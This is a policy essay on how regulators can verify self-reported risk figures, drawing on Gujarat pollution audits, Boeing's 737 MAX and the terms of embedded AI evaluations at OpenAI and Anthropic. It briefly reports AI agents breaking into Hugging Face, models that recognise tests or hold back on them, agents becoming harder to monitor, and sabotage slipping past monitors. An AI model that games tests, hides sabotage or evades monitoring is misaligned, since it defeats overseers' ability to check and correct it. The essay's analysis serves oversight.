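Every factory in the test group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. The researchers estimated that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to do them properly, but the new fee was only about 21,000 higher. An auditor who didn't fear being caught would have made more money by taking the fee and still inventing readings. Repeat measurements alone might not have worked either, because a factory that could choose its auditor would still have preferred a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues found signs that paying auditors for accuracy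 helped in the second year, but they didn't test it separately.

More frequent government inspections had less effect. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how retired board staff increased inspections at some factories from about two to four a year. The board cited these factories for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inspections posed a weak threat because several steps lay between an inspection and a penalty.

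The results might not carry over to a place where the regulator rarely punishes anyone. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten factories in the sample.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the person who checks a safety assessment may work for the firm that wrote it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

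Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so Boeing's safety assessment had to consider what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered it. Because the company assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds, it rated the failure in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic".

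This assumption determined how safe the design had to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure should happen less often than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less often than once in a billion. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too slowly, it could hardly have relied on one sensor.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the agency. Boeing later let the software move the tail about four times as far, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change.

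In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered its flight-control software, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then did its own risk analysis and estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

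The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes was alarming, but it was probably still too low. It was for a future fleet of several thousand aircraft, and only a few hundred were flying, so a second crash within months was unlikely by this estimate. The second crash happened in Ethiopia in March 2019, less than five months after the first, and killed 157 people.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the agency from delegating the review of a critical system until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The manufacturer's engineers still do most of the routine work, but the FAA must now examine the kind of assumption that proved wrong on the MAX.

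### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators of AI models have worked remotely, sending the models questions and tasks over the internet. An embedded evaluator works inside the AI company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. No law required this assessment, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were also voluntary.

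Companies can set the terms of an evaluation because evaluators need their consent. In October, METR (2025) published a review of OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. OpenAI had limited which recommendations METR could make, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. The companies could remove any confidential information about themselves, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor corrections.

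However, a company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not have told the public. Suppose ten companies take part in a similar exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave silently. The report would then show problems at one company in eight, when the true figure is three in ten. All four companies named in METR's report stayed, but readers of a future report on the same terms would not know whether any company had left.

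METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it objected to redactions only when it had strong grounds. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR's policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. This removes the financial conflict that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But a company that dislikes a report can still refuse access next time, much as a factory could hire a different auditor. A regulator that wants independent verifiers therefore has to control who gets access as well as who pays.

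METR had less time when it investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It sent two people, who worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. Charnock and colleagues write that the extra visits let the team address gaps in earlier versions of its report. But the investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

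In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised evaluators employee-like access.

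### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably, and none of the agreements gives the full access of an employee.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks there. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

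The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier projects:

| Assessment | Length | What the company may redact | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four-week assessment window | Any non-public information about itself | Companies could leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms | No access to the model involved |
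| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable | Restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The last restriction could matter a great deal, because Transluce's results might be the only independent evidence about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public won't see them. The unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will know what Transluce found. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for, whether OpenAI granted it, and how any refusals affected its conclusions. Auditors in other industries could usefully disclose the same information.

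METR's agreement covers one large training run. METR can decide what to look for within that run, but OpenAI says this is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is hardly an independent verifier if it might be bought by the company it checks.

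Critics objected most to the limits on talking to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages.

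Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it gives the company advance notice of what its staff have said. Employees may already have been cautious, since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders.

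OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. That's a fair defence of a first attempt that OpenAI wasn't legally obliged to make. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the original proposal.

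Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, provided the published report still describes the original problem, as METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports did.

### Making evaluators independent

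The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for credible assessments. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should also avoid any payment that depends on the result and significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, propose much more. They want companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar work, and to explain any refusal. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months, stating whether redactions affect their conclusions. The company would respond publicly to each report. If it failed to deal with a serious problem, the evaluators could go to its board and, in extreme cases, to the government.

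The case for continuous access is that AI companies change their models and safeguards so often that a review soon becomes outdated, and that a company can't prepare for evaluators who are always there. Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors, and to the largest American banks, where supervisors keep a permanent presence. But these inspectors and supervisors work for the government and the firms can't end their access, which puts them in a much stronger position than a private evaluator who works at an AI company by invitation.

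Evaluators who spend years at a company may also grow too close to its staff or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Rotation is difficult in a field with so few qualified people. Gujarat's experience suggests it isn't enough, since its old rules already limited how long an audit firm could work for one factory.

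Companies have serious reasons to limit access. An evaluator working in their offices may see valuable research unrelated to the assessment. Opponents in a lawsuit may also gain access to documents that a company shares with evaluators. OpenAI has reason to worry about this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company around the time it announced its assessors, over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

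Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage much of this risk with practical measures. A company could let evaluators work only on its laptops, forbid them to take copies away and keep them out of unrelated parts of the business. The agreement could also say what the company may redact and how both sides will respond to a court order. These measures would help keep a model's training methods secret without giving the company control over the findings.

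A regulator could borrow more from the Gujarat experiment than any of these proposals do. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could use it to pay evaluators and decide who assesses which company. A second evaluator could then repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. This would work for scores on a fixed set of tasks, but not for a judgment that a company's risk is "low". The researchers in Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy only because someone could go back to the chimney and measure the dust again, and there is no equivalent way to measure a company's risk.

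### Audit laws and voluntary accords

Legislators have started to require outside checks of AI companies. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) would require large AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock et al.). The developers would also have to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

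The word "retain" suggests that the developer hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The audit also covers compliance with the law, which is different from checking whether a risk estimate is right. Suppose a company promises in its framework to survey its researchers before it rates the risk from automated AI research. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the survey and followed its procedure. But the survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows that a company can do both and still have weak evidence for its rating.

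A law also needs to specify how sure the auditor must be. Accountants call it reasonable assurance when the auditor gathers enough evidence to say that the figures are free of material error, and limited assurance when the auditor does less work and says only that they found no sign of such an error. The EU's carbon market requires reasonable assurance and treats an error as material if it reaches 5 percent of reported emissions for most plants, or 2 percent for the largest. For a plant that reports 100,000 tonnes, the auditor must do enough work to find an error of 5,000 tonnes.

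An auditor can't apply a 5 percent threshold to a risk rating expressed in words. In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed grading AI audits instead by how thorough they are and how well they would withstand deception. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a short audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to mislead the auditor. On this scale, most of the AI assessments described here would rank low, because they were short and relied heavily on the company's good faith.

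As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That protection could give developers a strong reason to seek certification. But if several organisations competed for their business, the most lenient might attract the most clients unless the attorney general checked the organisations' work.

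AB 1405 dealt with that risk more directly. As introduced, it would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a regulator exclude dishonest auditors once it had caught them. But Gujarat's board could already exclude them, and false reports became much rarer only after someone began repeating the auditors' measurements.

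The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. According to ITPro, the company presented its four agreements partly as a way to meet this commitment. Because nobody can enforce the accord in court, OpenAI and its assessors still have to negotiate how much access is enough.

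The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it must normally have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators broadly need expertise in the risk in question, technical skill in testing models and suitable security. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

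## Penalties, default values and the duty to tell the truth

Measurements, audits and backtests discourage a firm from lying only if it expects to pay when one of them exposes it. A firm that cares only about money will report honestly when

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from understating

Suppose an AI developer would gain €100 million by understating a risk, because it could release a model several months earlier. Its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, and the regulator can fine it 3 percent of that, or €600 million. To deter the developer, the chance of detection must then be at least one in six. If the law instead caps the fine at $1 million, even certain detection would not be enough, because the gain is about a hundred times larger than the fine.

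A regulator can deter lying more effectively by also taking back the gain. A dishonest developer would then lose €700 million if caught, so a one-in-seven chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. With the $1 million cap, the regulator would still have to catch about 99 percent of lies.

The chance in the formula is the chance that the regulator both discovers the false figure and can prove it false. A regulator that repeats one vehicle test in five can easily prove that an invented result is false, so the chance is one in five and the penalty must be five times the gain. If a company falsely rates an AI system's risk as "low", the regulator might suspect a lie half the time but be able to prove it in only one in ten of those cases. The chance is then 5 percent, and the penalty would have to be €2 billion, more than three times the €600 million limit.

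Firms also act on the chance of being caught that they expect, which may be far from the true one. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties for its defeat devices. Such a penalty could hardly deter managers who believed that nobody would measure the cars' emissions on the road. But lawsuits and lost customers add to any fine, so some firms will be honest even where the formula predicts they will lie.

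### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator can get the same deterrence with fewer inspections if it charges less to firms that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers someone who breaks a rule and then decides whether to admit it. The developer in the example expects to pay one sixth of €600 million, or €100 million on average, if it says nothing. If the regulator offers to settle for slightly less than €100 million, the developer does better by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the offer doesn't encourage more violations.

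The regulator saves effort because it no longer has to investigate the firms that confess. If it oversees 60 firms and 12 of them break the rule, it must inspect ten to give each firm a one-in-six chance of an inspection. Once the 12 have reported themselves, it can keep the same chance for the other 48 by inspecting only eight. It can't stop inspecting, because firms will confess only while they fear an inspection. Kaplow and Shavell also count as a benefit the fact that firms pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

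Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, studied a plant whose pollution varies partly by chance. He found that self-reporting lets the regulator audit less often but requires it to punish more often, since every firm that confesses pays something. If penalties are expensive to collect, for instance because firms contest them in court, the extra cost can cancel part of the saving from fewer audits.

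Under its 2000 audit policy, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rule.

The argument fails when the possible harm is larger than the firm can pay. Suppose a developer worth €5 billion hides a danger that could cause €50 billion of damage. No fine can take more than €5 billion from it, so with a one-in-six chance of detection, the expected fine for staying silent is at most about €830 million. The regulator can't fine a developer that confesses more than that, because the developer would then stay silent. If the developer gains €1 billion by hiding the danger, it will do so whether or not the regulator offers a lower fine for confessing. A regulator that fears damage on this scale needs the power to stop a release before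 the harm occurs.

Firms also can't report errors they haven't noticed, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier before the company found it. If a regulator fines firms for every error they admit, some may decide not to look for errors. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the fear of being fined, but it could also reward a firm for staying ignorant. A regulator could instead require developers to test their filters every month and fine those that don't, because it is much easier to prove that a company skipped a test than that it lied about a risk.

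### Default values for missing or doubtful data

A regulator doesn't have to catch anyone if it can make poor data unprofitable. In the American acid rain programme, power stations must report sulphur dioxide for every hour they run, even if a monitor breaks. Federal rules fill the gap with a value that depends on the length of the gap and the monitor's past reliability:

| Share of past operating hours with valid readings | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap |
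|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 24 hours) | At least the 90th percentile of recent readings |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (gaps up to 8 hours) | At least the 95th percentile of recent readings |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could produce | Highest concentration the unit could produce |

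For example, a station might emit one ton an hour when its monitor reads 200 parts per million. The 90th percentile of its recent readings is 260, and the highest concentration it could produce is 800. If a reliable monitor breaks for 100 hours, the operator uses the 260 figure, reports 130 tons instead of about 100, and needs 30 extra allowances. If the monitor had worked less than 80 percent of the time, the operator would use the 800 figure and report 400 tons. This gives operators a reason to repair monitors quickly and keep a spare.

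An honest operator pays for 30 tons it never emitted, even though the breakdown was an accident. The reported national total is also slightly too high.

The rule can still miss brief spikes. If a station with a good record switches its monitor off for three hours while emissions double, the rule fills in the average of the normal-looking hours on either side. An operator about to burn much dirtier coal for a week might also prefer a default based on last month's readings. A default removes the reward for missing data only if it is at least as high as the true figure.

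Bank regulators limit the reward for optimistic models in a similar way. Under a 2017 agreement of the Basel Committee, a bank that uses its own models must compare the result with the Committee's standard formula and count

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled figure) and (0.725 × standard figure)

Countries are introducing this floor in stages. In the EU the percentage started at 50 in 2025 and will reach 72.5 in 2030.

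If a bank's standard figure is €100 billion, it must count at least €72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by lowering its modelled figure from €70 billion to €50 billion. It can still gain by lowering the figure from €90 billion to €75 billion, so the floor limits understatement but does not end it.

Banks with unusually safe loans must hold extra capital. If a bank's honest estimate is €55 billion, it must still hold capital against €72.5 billion, 32 percent more. At a capital ratio of 10 percent, it needs an extra €1.75 billion. The bank then has a reason to replace some of its safest loans with riskier ones that pay more interest, as long as the standard formula treats both alike.

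Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law sets a comparable default for AI risk estimates. A regulator could start with test scores, which can depend on how the evaluator counts attempts in which the model cheated. In tests for a dangerous ability, the regulator could count every such attempt as a success unless the developer showed otherwise. This would give developers a reason to fix tests that are easy to cheat on, but some would have to add safeguards to models that don't need them.

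### The EU's powers over AI developers

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only approach developers of general-purpose models informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and impose fines. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

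Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

The Commission must show that a company acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. Negligence is usually easier to prove than a lie, so the Commission could fine a careless company without evidence that it meant to mislead. But if a risk rating rests on uncertain judgements, the Commission would still have to show that a competent developer would have done better.

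*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a model's source code and parameters for an evaluation, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This goes well beyond what OpenAI agreed with its four outside assessors. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the developer to learn what the tests contain and prepare for the next ones.

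The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. These rules address much of the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer broke the law. Fines take longer. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years from the misconduct to decide on a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The long limit is useful because developers sometimes discover incidents months after they happen.

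### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's company represents AI developers in the EU. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the confusion.

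The developers had to reply to the AI Office's letters. Under the law on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested". Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company. The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", but the simple requests that Mondaq says companies may ignore concern certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms.

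The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but a month later Virkkunen still described investigations as only a possible next step. The same article quotes a Commission official saying the AI Act doesn't apply while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Under either interpretation, the Commission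 may find it hard to fine a developer for a false figure about a model that never leaves the company.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

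Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests.

The November questions should be more useful than a request for another risk rating, because others can check some of the answers. A company that reports three incidents when its logs show five has made a false statement, and a victim may come forward. But the threat of a fine for misleading answers is weak if nobody examines the logs. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including their computing power figures and evaluation results.

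### Fines in California and New York

American states set much smaller fines for AI developers. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. Violations include making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework.

When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that violations, including false statements, would carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. The table applies the deterrence condition to the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, treating one euro as equal to one dollar.

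| Law | Maximum fine for one false statement | Chance of detection needed if the lie gains 0.5 million | Chance needed if it gains 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 6 |
| SB 53 | 1 million | 1 in 2 | No chance is enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | 1 million | 1 in 2 | No chance is enough |
| RAISE Act, later violations | 3 million | 1 in 6 | No chance is enough |

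The state limits might deter a small lie, but not one that lets a company release an important model months earlier. Prosecutors could try to treat each repetition as a separate violation. Ten false statements could then cost the company up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York, still far less than the gain from an earlier release. The EU figures are also maximums, and the actual fine may be much lower because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider a company's commitments under the code of practice.

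California's penalty for breaking a published framework also gives companies a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. A developer that promises monthly tests risks a fine if it runs them every six weeks, while one that promises "appropriate" tests risks very little. Many of the companies' safety thresholds were already vague.

### Employees who know the figure is false

Employees often know about a false figure long before an outsider could find it. If k people know and each has an independent chance q of reporting it,

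chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With ten people and a 2 percent chance each, the chance of detection is 18 percent, just enough to deter the developer that would gain €100 million. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of detection falls to about 10 percent and the fine would have to exceed €1 billion. But employees don't decide independently, and one dismissal could make all ten more cautious.

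SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk at an AI developer when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An older state law protects any employee in California who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior.

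Since August 2026, the EU has protected employees with contracts under EU law from retaliation for reporting AI Act violations. The AI Office runs an online tool for such reports. Many people who prepare risk estimates at American companies probably have no such contract.

Neither of the Californian protections that Kodama and Chen describe covers reports to private evaluators such as METR. The dismissals at OpenAI show why this could matter. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety team, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

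Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

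Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, said it had never dismissed anyone for that, and declined to discuss the case further.

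Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern. If Korbak worked in California, the law might protect his warnings to his superiors, provided they described a danger as the law defines it. His conversations with METR would be harder to defend under that law.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is only his account, but such fear would matter because OpenAI's assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Lawmakers could reassure employees by adding approved evaluators to the list of people they may safely report to, with rules on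 how the evaluators must protect trade secrets.

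## Which AI risk figures can be verified

A fine for false figures can deter companies only if the regulator can show that a figure is false. That depends on both the regulator's powers and the figure itself. Checks that succeeded or failed in other industries suggest six conditions that a self-reported figure should meet.

### Six conditions

A risk figure can be verified only if it is precise enough for a test to show that it is wrong, and a rating of "low" is too vague for that. Levy and Perl propose that the regulator set both the maximum failure rate and the range of inputs, so that anyone who repeated the test could confirm or refute the developer's certificate. Without a stated range, a developer could dismiss any failure as an unusual case.

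Someone must also be able to measure or estimate the quantity in a way that the firm doesn't control. METR repeated a mistake in Anthropic's survey because it worked from the company's summary. Aircraft measurements, by contrast, found methane that the emission factors had missed. A rival model is only partly independent if it takes some of its inputs from the firm, as the NRC's reactor models do.

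Regulators can verify a figure from a test only if the product behaves in the test as it does in use. Otherwise, repeating the test just reproduces the misleading result, as happened with Volkswagen's cars and might happen with an AI model that recognises tests.

A predicted failure rate can be checked against outcomes only if failures are frequent enough to count, since n trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3/n. Near-misses can stand in for accidents if someone can work out how close each one came. Frequency matters less where direct measurement is possible. For example, an inspector who can sample the water doesn't need years of past results.

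Whoever checks a firm's risk figures needs access to the firm and independence from it. A checker that depends on the firm may report what the firm wants to hear, as many auditors in Gujarat did. AI evaluators often have to choose between access and independence, because they need the company's permission to come back.

Finally, the penalty for misreporting has to exceed the firm's gain, after allowing for the chance that nobody proves the misreporting. Otherwise the firm can treat the fine as a business expense, and even a figure that outsiders could check may be false.

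### Four figures from AI developers

The table applies these conditions to four figures that a developer might report.

| Condition | Score on a capability test | Count of incidents | Expected yearly damage from cyber misuse | "Very low" misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise enough to be wrong | Yes, if the developer states the test procedure | Yes, if a rule defines an incident | Yes, if it states a range, a period and the attacks covered | No |
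| Route outside the firm's control | Yes, a repeat test | Partly, through victims and the press | For some factors | No |
| Same behaviour in test and use | Doubtful | Not needed for a count of real events | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Enough outcomes or precursors | Yes, hundreds of attempts | Yes for minor incidents, no for catastrophes | Many attacks, but few that anyone can trace to one AI model | A few precursors |
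| Access and independence | By law in the EU, mostly by consent elsewhere | By law in the EU, mostly by consent elsewhere | Outsiders can build the model but lack data on criminals | By law in the EU, mostly by consent elsewhere |
| Misreporting costs more than it gains | Possibly in the EU | Possibly in the EU, if someone checks the logs | Unlikely | No |

A capability score comes closest to meeting all six. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts at a set of hacking tasks. A government institute then makes 100 attempts with the same model version, tools and scoring rule, and counts 55 successes. If the true rate were 40 percent, fewer than one in 500 such tests would produce 55 or more successes, so the reported score is very probably wrong.

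Even a confirmed score is best read as a minimum, because the model may have held back or the evaluators may have given it poor software. Secrecy also makes tests harder to repeat. Ziosi and colleagues describe "mutual privacy", a problem in which the developer wants to protect its designs and the outside testers want to protect their results. They find that researchers have barely explored this problem, although some have proposed secure computing environments and encrypted tests.

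Incident counts are harder to check because a company may leave out an incident on purpose or never notice it. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database offer a second route, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that reporting to them is voluntary and that they don't share a common format. With compatible lists, a regulator could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a company reports 20 incidents in a year, an outside database lists ten at the same company, and five appear on both lists. The company reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it also reported half of the rest, there were about

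20 / 0.5 = 40 incidents

Conspicuous incidents probably tend to appear on both lists and quiet ones on neither, which would make the estimate too low. The regulator could still conclude from it that 20 is probably far below the full number.

The statement that misalignment risk is "very low" fails almost every condition. "Very low" has no agreed meaning, and Ziosi and colleagues note that nobody has relevant historical data on loss of control.

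A regulator could verify more by asking for narrower figures that support the rating. A developer might claim, for instance, that its monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of sabotage attempts. An evaluator could test this by planting 300 attempts in the company's systems. If the monitor caught them all, the evaluator could accept the claim with 95 percent confidence for attempts of that kind. However, a capable model might hide its sabotage better than the evaluator did. The test also measures only how often the safeguard fails, not how often a model would attempt sabotage.

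### A damage estimate with invented numbers

Expected damage from cyber misuse is a more promising figure, because it has units and outsiders can check parts of it. The following example uses invented numbers and the four factors in SaferAI's models:

200 attackers × 5 attempts a year × 2% success × $1 million = $20 million a year

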